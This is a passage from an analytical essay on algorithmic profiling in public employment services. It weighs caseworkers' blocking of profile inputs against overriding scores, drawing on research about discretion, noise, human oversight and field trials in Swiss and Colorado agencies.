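The effect is clearest in foster care. In Highsmith's model, each home takes one child at a time, and there are typically fewer homes than children. If an entry kept a child out of a home, blocking it can give that child a home that would have gone to a second child, who may then get the home that a third would have had.

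Displacing another client is a poor reason on its own to refuse a block. If Irena belongs in the middle group, the client who loses the seat was only going to get it because of a misleading entry on Irena's file. However, Irena's caseworker cannot see that other client, who might have needed the course more.

The amount of displacement to expect depends on whom the agency scores and when. Holl and colleagues report about 440,000 cases with complete records at the start of unemployment, of which 4%, or 17,600, fell in the low range. If blocking moved a quarter of those up, a share invented for illustration, the middle group of about 280,000 would grow by less than 2%. Among the roughly 50,000 cases at twelve months of unemployment, 45% fell in the low range. Moving a quarter of those up would add about 5,600 people to the 27,500 above that range, an increase of a fifth. Blocking would therefore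 put the most pressure on places among the long-term unemployed, whose files are also the most likely to contain old entries.

The agency could reserve two of the twenty seats for clients who qualify because a caseworker blocked an input, and compare their claims on a fixed date. It should also leave existing offers in place, so a late block counts only towards the next course. Both rules let the people deciding see the competing claims. But they also mean two other clients miss out from the start, Irena may wait months, and a reserved seat could stay empty if nobody claims it.

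### When a blank becomes bad news

Where a higher score brings more help, staff have no reason to block an entry that raises it. If they block only unfavourable entries, anyone who sees a blank can guess that it hides something unfavourable. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the underlying argument in 1981, using sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but do not have to. The seller with the best goods proves it. Buyers then know that a seller who gives no proof has something less than the best, and they offer less, so the seller with the next-best goods gives proof too. This continues until only the sellers with the worst goods give no proof, and buyers assume that any goods without proof are the worst.

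A model can also end up treating a blank health entry as an impairment, without any reasoning about motives. When the agency retrains it on records with some blank health entries, the blank gets the weight that best fits the outcomes of the clients who had one. If all of those clients were impaired, the weight would be close to −0.67, and Marta's score would return to about 17.4% with the block still in place.

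*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) measured this penalty in eight datasets. In six of them the researchers created the blanks, making the chance of a blank depend on the value it hid, and the other two had real gaps. They trained one model with the optional entry, filling blanks with zero, and another without it, then compared the predictions for people who had left the entry blank. In a set of criminal records where the optional entry was the number of earlier offences, 51% of those people got the favourable prediction without the entry and 33% with it. In a diabetes dataset the share fell from 60% to 45%. The penalties were smaller in the datasets with real gaps, at about 5 points in one and under 3 in the other, where the difference was within the margin of error. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size in an employment office is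 unknown.

Caseworkers might also have better reasons for blocking an input than self-interested sellers have for withholding information. If they blocked the tick only for clients who had recovered, and those clients did as well as people who were never ill, the model would give the blank a weight near zero. In practice, some blocked clients will not have recovered, so a recovered client's score would depend on how careful other clients' caseworkers had been. Take 100 blocked clients with profiles like Marta's. If 70 have recovered, the average chance across all 100 is 25.6%, and a model that gives each of them that score puts them just above the illustrative line. If only 60 have recovered, the average is 24.4% and all 100 fall below it.

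Leemann and colleagues propose preventing the penalty by adding, for every training record that contains the optional entry, a copy with the entry removed and the outcome kept. In their health insurance example, three customers have the same plan. Two share fitness data and cost $3,000 and $5,000 to treat, while the third does not share it and costs $64,000. A model trained on the original records would predict $64,000 for anyone on that plan who leaves the entry blank. With the copies added, the records with a blank entry cover all three customers, so the model predicts their average, $24,000. In the criminal records, this method brought the share of favourable predictions for people with blank entries back to 51%.

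The protected model was less accurate than the ordinary one. When people withheld the entry only when doing so helped them, the protected model misclassified 40.9% of cases in the criminal records, compared with 36.7% for the ordinary model. Never using the entry was worse, at 42.9%. The protected model's extra errors mainly affected people who withheld the entry, since predictions for those who shared it stayed about as accurate.

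The method only partly protects a client like Marta. It gives a blocked client the average for everyone with the same remaining entries, about 22% in her case, so she isn't penalized for the blank but stays in the low group. The method would also discard the doctor's letter, because it assumes that the recorded values are correct and that withholding them is purely the client's choice.

### What blocks do to later training data

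Blocking an input for some clients can also lower the scores of others. Suppose 100 clients have the health tick. Forty have recovered, and 12 of those find work. Sixty are still ill, and 6 of those find work. The model gives a client with the tick an 18% chance of finding work. Caseworkers then block the tick for half of the recovered clients, and the agency leaves those 20 records, including 6 clients who found work, out of the ticked group when it retrains the model. Of the 80 who remain, 12 find work, so the model now gives a client with the tick a 15% chance. The tick has become a better sign of lasting illness, which lowers the score by three percentage points for recovered clients whose caseworkers never asked about their health.

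The services clients receive complicate the training data further. If Irena gets onto the course and finds a job, her record enters the next round of training as a woman over 50 with a health tick who found work, and the model cannot separate the effect of the course from that of her recovery. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes the opposite case, a loop in which people in the low group get less support, do worse, and so appear to confirm their low scores. Blocks would interrupt that loop for the few clients who got them.

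The 2018 model used cases from 2015 and 2016 because its developers had to wait to see who found work. Blocks made now would likewise take at least two years to start shifting the two-year scores, and by then many of the caseworkers who made them will have changed jobs.

The agency can avoid much of the damage by applying blocks only when it calculates a client's score and training the model on the original values. The ticked group then still includes its recovered members, and the model cannot develop a weight for blanks. Restoring a blocked value is also simple, because the software goes back to the one on file. The agency should also log the dates of each block and the services that followed, to check later whether blocked clients did better than their original scores predicted. With few blocks and a two-year wait, that check will take time to become useful.

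Training on the original values also has a drawback for the client. Irena's tick would still affect other people's scores after the agency had agreed to ignore it in hers, and she may feel that the agency has kept only half of its promise. Outdated ticks would also stay in the data, so the weight would still be based on both people who are ill and people who used to be. An expiry date would fix that, but caseworkers would then have to ask every client with a tick whether it still applies.

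## When individual judgement helps and when it makes decisions inconsistent

The calculations for Marta and Irena assumed that the caseworker had a good reason for each block. Across a whole agency, some blocks will be poorly justified, and similar clients will be treated differently because their caseworkers judge differently. Whether caseworkers should be able to block parts of a profile depends on how often they improve on the algorithm and how much variation the agency will accept.

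### What rules and profiles leave out

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) made the classic case that agencies cannot do without discretion. He argued that the work of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens is often too complicated to reduce to instructions, and that people want these officials to show compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. More rules do not necessarily remove the need for discretion. The regulations in most American welfare departments were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only be expected to follow the basic ones, so someone still had to use discretion to choose which of the others to apply.

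Lipsky's example of the Veterans Administration hospitals shows what a rule can miss. The hospitals could treat only inpatients, but people awaiting admission could have blood tests and similar care beforehand. Few patients on this pre-admission list were ever admitted. Lipsky infers that doctors were using the list to treat people who needed care but not a hospital stay. When the agency began allowing outpatient treatment, one hospital's list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months. The change of policy suggests that the doctors had found a real gap in the rules, although they had to misdescribe patients as awaiting admission in order to treat them.

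He also says discretion survives partly because it helps staff think well of themselves and leads clients to feel that their welfare depends on the person they deal with. This may explain why agencies keep discretion, but it is not evidence that discretion leads to better decisions.

Caseworkers also have information that the algorithm lacks. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, reports that the Swedish employment service asks new clients whether they will start a job or a course within 90 days, because those who will are normally ineligible for its programmes. The service's algorithm uses personal characteristics, job-search details, past registrations and statistics about the client's postcode, so it cannot account for a job contract the client signed last week. It also relies heavily on the postcode, because the service had little data on individuals, so two neighbours with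 very different prospects can get similar scores.

Extra information improves a caseworker's judgement only when it is reliable and the caseworker gives it roughly the right weight. A caseworker's impression of a client's motivation after one remote meeting, for example, is information the algorithm lacks, but it may be worthless.

The algorithm may also predict something other than the outcome the policy is meant to achieve. The Swedish service trained its model on its own register of who had found work or started full-time studies. When staff checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes of such outcomes that were missing from the register. The model therefore learned to predict registered outcomes, which leave out some people who found work or started studying.

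### Who needs help and who gains from it

Even with perfect records and accurate predictions of unemployment, a service can give help to the wrong person. Rambjer distinguishes allocating help by need, where it goes to the people most at risk of staying unemployed, from allocating it efficiently, where it goes to the people whose chances it improves most. The Swedish service wants to do both, but its algorithm predicts only the risk.

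Suppose three clients want the last place on the forklift course. All the figures are invented.

| Client | Chance of work without the course | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Irena | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Petra | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

An algorithm that predicted the second column perfectly would rank Anton as most in need, even though the course would hardly help him and would help Irena ten times as much. Ranking clients by risk produces the most employment only if the gain from the course shrinks steadily as a client's chance of finding work without it rises. Rambjer notes that existing studies generally find larger gains among high-risk jobseekers. But they often compare broad groups, such as people above and below the median risk, so they are little help in choosing between two clients competing for one place.

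Choosing Anton is not necessarily a mistake, since an agency may think it owes most to the people who are worst off. Rambjer's formula makes the choice explicit. The value of giving someone a place is

α × (risk of unemployment) + (1 − α) × (gain)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the agency cares about need. Anton's value is 0.90α + 0.02(1 − α) and Irena's is 0.70α + 0.20(1 − α). The two are equal when α is about 0.47, so Anton gets the place if the agency gives need more weight than that, and Irena gets it otherwise.

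The value of α is a political choice, and if the agency doesn't set it, each caseworker will choose her own. A caseworker who picks Irena over Anton may be correcting for something the algorithm ignores, or she may be replacing the agency's priorities with hers. She also has to guess the gain, which is harder to observe than the risk. Rambjer found that Swedish caseworkers who departed from the algorithm did worse on average on both need and efficiency, so staff may not improve decisions even where there is room to do so.

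### Equal treatment, noise and favour

The first argument for consistency is fairness. If Irena and an identical client get different decisions, at least one of them has grounds to complain. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this variation noise, in their book of that name. Sunstein's lecture *Algorithms Eliminate Noise (and That Is Very Good)* defines it as variability in judgements that should be identical, including when the same official decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. A review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books mentions child custody and immigration among the fields where noise occurs.

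Noise also makes decisions less accurate. Statisticians often measure error by averaging the squared misses. This equals the square of the bias (the average miss) plus the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true chance for clients like Irena is 30%. A model that gives all of them 24% has a squared error of 36. Caseworkers whose estimates average exactly 30%, but with a standard deviation of 10 points, have a squared error of 100, so their estimates are typically further from the truth than the model's. If their standard deviation were 5 points, their squared error would be 25, which is lower than the model's.

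Discretion also allows prejudice and favouritism. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch office that once awarded student grants case by case. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. Software that calculates grants from recorded income prevents both kinds of decision.

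Lipsky describes a rule that the Boston Housing Authority adopted in 1968 to racially integrate its housing projects. Applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused would go to the bottom of the list. Many staff objected and were particularly concerned for the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processed the others routinely. Files often went missing, so a worker could help an applicant just by finding her file. The rule's exceptions for hardship were reasonable, but staff used them to restore the discretion the rule was meant to remove.

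Officials can also be strict with the wrong people. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Sunstein, Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses research by Kleinberg and colleagues on judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If the strictest judges had detained the same number of people but chosen the riskiest, the resulting reduction in crime would have been 75.8% larger. This is strong evidence that those judges chose poorly whom to detain, but it doesn't apply well to employment services. As Rambjer points out, detention prevents the most crime when it is used on the riskiest defendants, so the judge's task is almost entirely to predict risk well. A training course, however, may do little for the client at greatest risk.

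### When the consistent rule is wrong

An algorithm that treats everyone alike can also make the same mistake about everyone. If health entries have no end date, the algorithm lowers the score of every recovered client in the country, while a caseworker who misjudges old injuries harms only her own clients. In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) accepts a version of this objection, noting that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if discrimination has shaped its inputs or the outcome it predicts. He still thinks that properly built algorithms hold promise for reducing discrimination.

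Bovens and Zouridis trace how discretion in the Dutch student grants office moved from officials to the people who designed its computer system. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. The system's designers now decided what vague terms meant and which databases to connect. They built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the software, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

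Dutch speeding fines also became less flexible when they were automated. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system introduced in 1990, so every driver caught where a sign was missing would get the same unfair fine. Bovens and Zouridis regard this rigidity as a form of arbitrariness because it ignores facts that matter to the case.

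An agency can at least correct a shared mistake for everyone at once. Changing the software could fix the travel expenses for every student, but no single change would have stopped officials from guessing what girls spent on clothes. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and the people affected may not know that others are too. Bovens and Zouridis therefore want agencies to publish their decision rules and consult panels of clients. They also recommend hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when the result is plainly unjust. The Boston case shows how staff can abuse such clauses, so an agency that adopts them needs to check who benefits.

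Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that apply detailed legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether teaching or nursing could change in the same way. Employment counselling is somewhere in between, because checking whether a client has a job offer is routine but judging whether a course will help her is not.

### When overrides reduce mistakes

Suppose an algorithm sorts 1,000 clients into those who need help and those who don't, and gets 300 of them wrong. Staff override 80 of its results. Because there are only two categories, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so staff reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than 40 of their overrides are correct.

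Suppose a profile makes 300 mistakes and staff override 80 of its decisions. If 45% of those 80 decisions were wrong, staff correct 36 mistakes and create 44, so the total rises to 308. If 60% were wrong, they correct 48 and create 32, and the total falls to 284. For any share p, the total is 300 + 80(1 − 2p), so overrides reduce mistakes only when more than half of the overridden decisions were wrong.

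Overrides reduce the total number of mistakes only if staff are right in more than half of them. Staff who picked clients at random would be right 30% of the time and would raise the total from 300 mistakes to 332. A better algorithm makes the threshold even harder to reach. If it got only 100 clients wrong, random overrides would be right 10% of the time, but staff would still need to be right in more than half.

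The threshold of one half is right only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. Suppose that denying help to someone who needs it does three times as much harm as giving it to someone who doesn't. An override that grants help is then worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of being right, while an override that withdraws help needs more than 75%. An agency with spare places could reasonably make it easier to override in the client's favour than against her. When places are scarce, the calculation should also include the harm to the person who loses one.

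An agency can only estimate these shares. If Irena takes the course and finds work, nobody can observe whether she would have found it anyway.

The number of mistakes also doesn't show whether similar clients got similar treatment. Suppose two identical clients meet different caseworkers, one who overrides 2% of cases and one who overrides 20%. If those rates apply to clients like them, the first client has a 1 in 50 chance of an override and the second has a 1 in 5 chance, so they will get different results about 21% of the time. If the first kind of caseworker sees two-thirds of an agency's clients and the second kind sees the rest, the overall override rate would be 8%, the same 80 cases in 1,000, and that average would hide the difference between caseworkers.

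A gap between two caseworkers' override rates could arise because one has more unusual clients. That is unlikely at the central offices Rambjer studied in Sweden, where clients book a time and the system assigns them a caseworker more or less at random. Equal override rates would not guarantee consistency either. If both caseworkers overrode 8% of cases but chose them independently, two identical clients, one seen by each caseworker, would still get different results about 15% of the time.

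Making caseworkers' override rates more similar can increase mistakes. If 60% of each caseworker's overrides are right, the one who overrides 20% of cases makes 260 mistakes per 1,000 clients, and the one who overrides 2% makes 296. Requiring everyone to override only 2% of cases would then make treatment more equal but less accurate. If only 45% of overrides are right, the totals are 320 and 302, and the same requirement would make treatment both more equal and more accurate. A manager who sees a high override rate therefore needs to check a sample of the overrides before restricting or encouraging them.

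### Does oversight excuse a bad tool?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that agencies should rely on such overrides at all. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents that call for human oversight, and compared the expected benefits with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that people cannot reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and so accept wrong results and reject correct ones. He argues that promising oversight also does harm, because it reassures the public about tools that agencies should not be using.

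He argues that an agency may want overrides for one of two reasons. If it distrusts the algorithm's accuracy, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. If the algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add what is missing or stop using the algorithm. On this view, Irena's agency should put an end date on health entries instead of asking every caseworker to watch for old ones.

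Green's main legal example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a score predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it can't affect sentences, and that if it does affect them, it has to be good enough to justify that influence.

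He also argues that oversight shifts blame onto frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An employment service could similarly blame Irena's caseworker for failing to override her score, even though managers had chosen a health field with no date.

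One reply is that repairs take time, and Irena needs a decision before the course starts. An agency can let her caseworker intervene while it fixes the field. Withdrawing the tool also has drawbacks. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that officials should compare an algorithm with the human decisions it would replace, rather than with perfection. Human decisions can be very bad, as they were at the old Dutch grants office.

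Another reply is that no repair will make a profile complete, because it will always miss some recent events, such as a contract signed last week. Green allows for this by suggesting that people should make decisions that call for a lot of discretion, with help from an algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit. His position is coherent, but it leaves the agency with the noise that the algorithm was supposed to reduce.

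Much of Green's evidence also comes from laboratory tasks and criminal courts, where researchers mostly measure how accurately people predict a single outcome. That measure can undervalue a caseworker who is trying to send help where it does the most good. He does cite one evaluation in which child welfare screeners overrode many of their tool's errors. But the Swedish caseworkers did worse on both of the service's aims, which weakens the reply.

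None of these replies answers Green's point about blame, which would hold even if staff were excellent at spotting errors. He wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and get public approval before they use it. The experiments may be difficult to design. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests can check documentation or the accuracy of outputs, but cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective. A test would also have to reproduce normal working conditions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that time pressure and productivity targets push officials towards routine acceptance, so they may seldom use a formal right to override.

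### Blocking an input or overriding the result

Most of these arguments concern output overrides. Input suppression does better on some counts and worse on others, as this comparison sets out.

| Issue | Input suppression | Output override |
|---|---|---|
| A circumstance that no field covers | Cannot help, because there is nothing to block | Lets the caseworker act on it |
| A recorded fact that misleads | Identifies the fact and recalculates the score | Changes the decision but leaves the fact in use |
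| An algorithm that predicts need when the aim is benefit | Fits badly, since every entry may be sound | Fits, if the caseworker can judge the benefit |
| Noise between caseworkers | The same block on the same profile gives the same score, but staff may differ on whether to block | Staff may differ on whether to override and on where to move the client |
| Prejudice and favour | Easy to compare by field, but staff can pick a field for its effect | Plainly the caseworker's own decision, though her reason may be vague |
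| Faults in the tool | Repeated blocks point to a particular field | Repeated overrides show a problem but not its cause |

Blocks are easier to audit than overrides because each one is tied to a specific disputed fact. The Swedish service requires caseworkers to give a reason when they depart from a recommendation of job-search assistance. In Rambjer's data they gave 3,161 reasons, and in 86% of cases they typed their own explanation instead of choosing one of eight categories. She had to classify the typed answers by hand. A log of blocks would already be sorted by field. A reviewer could check every blocked health entry for a doctor's letter and see whether some caseworkers blocked the entry only for certain kinds of client.

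Blocking an entry can hide the caseworker's real reason for a decision. Suppose she wants Irena on the forklift course mainly because Irena seems determined. The profile has no field for determination, so she blocks the health entry, which puts Irena in the middle group. A reviewer reading the log would think she doubted the entry about Irena's back, check the medical evidence and never learn the actual reason. If the caseworker had overridden the group instead, she would have had to defend her opinion of Irena, and a colleague could have disagreed with it.

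Many blocks will leave the client in the same group. If staff block entries for 80 clients and only 30 change group, the number of mistakes can change by at most 30, and the test of being right more than half the time applies to those 30. An agency that recorded only changes of group would miss most of the interventions, including any failed attempts to move a client to another group.

An employment service therefore has reason to offer both controls and keep separate records of them. The software could require the caseworker to record which group she thinks the client belongs in, and why, before it shows the score without the blocked entry, so that a block doesn't hide a wider judgement. Green mentions a similar technique, asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, as a promising way to improve how people and algorithms work together. If the new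 score put Irena in a different group from the one her caseworker had recorded, the caseworker would have to accept the result or override it openly.

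## Experiments on how people use the power to override

Letting caseworkers both override a profile's output and block its inputs makes sense if they mostly step in when the profile is wrong. Researchers have studied how people use this kind of power, in laboratories, in surveys about invented cases, and in working agencies. The experiments all tested output overrides or advice that people could ignore, and none let anyone block an input.

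### A little control makes an algorithm more acceptable

Psychologists call people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect "algorithm aversion". In a 2015 experiment, most participants relied on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it make mistakes, participants were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm beat the human.

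In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to overcome people's reluctance to use algorithms. In the first of three studies, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model based on the same nine facts and the records of thousands of students. The researchers told them that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Participants could earn up to $5, minus $1 for every five points of average error, so anyone who copied the model could expect about $2.

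One group had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 students. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 points if they chose the model. A third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. The fourth group saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. In the second study, how much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference to their choice, so they seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot of it. In the third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more willing to use an algorithm again. The effect may have little to do with computers, since a supplementary study found the same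 preference when the forecasts came from another person.

The better performance does not mean that the adjustments improved the forecasts. Even if adjustments make an algorithm's forecasts worse, a group can still gain from being allowed to make them if enough of its members would otherwise have relied on their own weaker judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse.

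Suppose that people's own forecasts miss by 25 points on average, the model's by 17.5, and the model's forecasts after people adjust them by 19. If adjusting isn't allowed and 40% of people use the model instead of their own forecasts, the average miss is 22 points. If adjusting is allowed and 75% use the model, the average miss falls to 20.5 because more people use the model, even though their adjustments make its forecasts less accurate.

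An employment service that already sorts every client by score does not need to persuade staff to use the model. If the experiment's figures held there, letting staff adjust the scores would raise the average error from 17.5 to 19. The experiment cannot show how often what caseworkers alone know about a client would offset this increase, because participants had only the same nine facts as the model.

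The participants also had a reasonably good model. If control makes people think better of whatever they control, it could make them think better of a poor model too. A caseworker who has blocked one bad entry may trust the rest of the profile too much.

A block is also a limited adjustment, but its size depends on the model's weights. For Marta, changing the health entry to "no" moves the score much further than removing her care duties would. Since the laboratory participants cared little about how far they could move a forecast, even blocks with small effects might make staff more willing to accept a score. But those participants could see the forecast change by the amount they chose. A caseworker who blocks an entry and finds the client still in the low group may feel that she has no control.

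Results from students may also not apply to professionals. The participants in the first study were 22 years old on average. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer algorithmic advice to human advice, but it also found that experienced professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, of whom only 31% used algorithms for clinical predictions. Caseworkers may therefore be less willing than students to use an algorithm.

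### Advice that fits what people already think

Automation bias is the opposite danger, in which people accept a computer's advice even when other information shows it is wrong. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both in three Dutch experiments with invented cases. The first had 605 participants, the second 904, and the third 1,345 civil servants.

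Three experiments tested for automation bias by attributing the same prediction to an algorithm for some participants and to a human expert for others. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments. This suggests that people don't defer to computers in particular, but it doesn't show that officials notice wrong scores. The result would have been the same if participants had overtrusted the algorithm and the expert equally.

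The second experiment did find selective adherence. Participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether the advice came from software or from an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert to it. That is plausible, but officials might also differ from other citizens, or might have given the answers they thought proper so soon after the scandal.

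In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether a recommendation matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust.

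It is partly sensible for an experienced officer to favour advice that matches her own view, since that advice is more likely to be right if her view is usually sound. But the software can correct her mistakes only when its advice differs from her view. She disregards the advice in those cases, so the software helps her least where she is most mistaken.

Neither study gave people access to the inputs, but both suggest that a caseworker would look for an entry to block when the score surprises her. If she already expects a 51-year-old warehouse worker to struggle, a score of 24% looks right to her and she has no reason to question the health tick. A colleague who thinks Irena is employable will search the profile for what lowered the score and find the old injury, which the first caseworker misses despite having the same control. An agency could reduce this difference by having caseworkers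 go through the dated entries with every client before the software shows a score.

### Three trials in working agencies

Three field trials gave staff predictions about their clients, for a random selection of caseworkers or cases. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports on a trial in Swiss employment offices. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a trial in a child protection agency in Colorado. The trials differ in what staff could control.

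| Trial | What staff saw | Control over the decision | Control over the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behncke and colleagues | Expected months of stable work after each type of programme | Complete; caseworkers could ignore the advice without giving a reason | None described |
| Arni and Körtner | Expected days of unemployment | Complete | Caseworkers recorded some inputs before seeing the prediction; no way to block one described |
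| Grimon and Mills | A risk score from 1 to 20 | Complete within the law; a team decided | None described |

All three trials compared having the prediction with not having it. None compared staff who could override it with staff who could not, so the trials show how staff behave when they have discretion but cannot isolate the effect of giving it to them.

### Recommendations that caseworkers did not open

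Switzerland piloted a statistical system in 21 employment offices in 2005. Evaluations of its training and employment programmes had been disappointing, and earlier research suggested that caseworkers chose among them no better than random assignment would. The researchers gave about half of the regular caseworkers in each office access to the system's predictions. After caseworkers without clients dropped out, 142 had access and 132 did not.

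For each client, the system estimated how many months of stable employment to expect over the next year if the client started each type of programme now, or started none for now. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. The system updated its estimates every two weeks and marked the options that were statistically better than the rest. The researchers suggested that caseworkers choose one of those. Caseworkers had an hour's introduction and could then look up any of their clients online.

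The system made predictions for 18,713 jobseekers whose caseworkers had access to them, but caseworkers looked at the predictions for only 37% of these jobseekers. In Geneva they hardly looked at all. Over the next 90 days, caseworkers' actions matched the system's first choice for 12% of jobseekers, and any of its best options for 29%. The researchers also computed predictions for the control group, without showing them to anyone, to see how often caseworkers would match the advice by chance. They concluded that access had not significantly changed caseworkers' behaviour. J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* likewise reports that the information had no impact on the choice of programme.

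It would be badly misleading to read the 12% match between recommendations and decisions as an 88% override rate, because the caseworker never saw the advice for nearly two-thirds of the jobseekers. The researchers know this only because the system recorded every access. Without such a record, an agency cannot tell whether caseworkers rejected the advice or never looked at it.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the account by Bauer and colleagues, who credit what appears to be the same pilot with some positive effects on finding work. The predictions were supposed to help by changing which programmes people attended, so if that didn't change, any improvement in employment needs another explanation.

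Behncke and colleagues think caseworkers either ignored the system or were overconfident in their own experience. Many caseworkers may also have had little interest in a forecast of months employed in the coming year. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation, 35% named long-term reintegration, and only 25% chose rapid reintegration, which the law emphasises. The system's categories were also broad. Körtner and Bonoli point out that a system that recommends "computer training" still leaves the caseworker to choose the specific course, which is the harder part of the decision.

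Caseworkers in the pilot followed the advice so rarely that the pilot did not show whether following it would have helped clients. By contrast, an American programme from the 1990s referred unemployed people to services automatically, in order of their predicted risk of using up their benefits. Behncke and colleagues cite a randomised evaluation in Kentucky, which found that the programme shortened benefit receipt by 2.2 weeks, although another estimate, based on administrative data, was half a week at most. Automatic referral works even if caseworkers never open the advice, but it makes no use of what they know.

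A block control would probably have done little in the Swiss pilot, because caseworkers usually didn't know what the system had recommended. It is more useful where the score decides something by default, as it would for Irena.

### Predictions that changed the wrong effort

In Fribourg, the cantonal employment service predicted how long each new jobseeker would take to find work, so that caseworkers could give early help to those at risk of long unemployment. At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the client's motivation, self-confidence, job search, salary expectations and applications. The software combined her answers with administrative records, about 250 variables in all. She also wrote down her own estimate of how long the client would be unemployed. The software then showed its prediction for a random half of each caseworker's clients. The analysis covers 3,183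 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers, from October 2013 to February 2014.

The service wanted caseworkers to put more effort into clients with long predicted spells of unemployment, but caseworkers put more into those with short ones. Among clients predicted to find work within 90 days, showing the prediction raised the share who had a second meeting within a month by about 6 percentage points. It had almost no effect for clients with longer predictions, and there was no clear change in programme places, sanctions or the number of applications required in any group.

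The clients who got more meetings also left unemployment sooner. Showing a prediction of short unemployment raised their chance of finding work within three months by 6 to 7 percentage points, with no detectable loss of later earnings. Arni and Körtner describe a similar gain at twelve months, but their estimate is too imprecise to establish it. The best-supported result is that people who were already expected to find work quickly found it slightly earlier.

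The caseworkers were responding to weak predictions, which explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. The caseworkers' own estimates were also weak, explaining 3.3%. About 60% of the predictions differed from the caseworker's estimate in the right direction. This may partly be because caseworkers were too optimistic and the software was slightly less so, in which case guessing a longer period of unemployment than the caseworker did would often be right.

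### Why a good forecast can put pressure on staff

Arni and Körtner's explanation is that caseworkers want to avoid blame. Supervisors in Switzerland monitor how quickly clients find work and discuss the figures with caseworkers. When a client stays unemployed for a long time, the caseworker can usually say that the case was hard, but this excuse is weaker if the software had predicted 60 days of unemployment. Caseworkers therefore treat the prediction as a target and focus their effort on clients for whom they might otherwise miss it.

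In the simplest version of their model, a supervisor expects the client to find work within κp days, where p is the prediction and κ is a number expressing how strict the supervisor is. The caseworker herself expects b days if she makes no extra effort. To avoid blame, she must shorten the spell by at least the share

1 − κp/b

provided that κp is less than b. Suppose κ is 1 and she expects 100 days. A prediction of 120 days asks nothing extra of her, whereas a prediction of 80 requires her to shorten the spell by 20%. If she expects 300 days and the prediction is 80, she would have to shorten it by 73%. She may decide that she will miss the target whatever she does and put her effort elsewhere. The pressure should therefore be greatest when the prediction is short and she also thinks the client's prospects are good.

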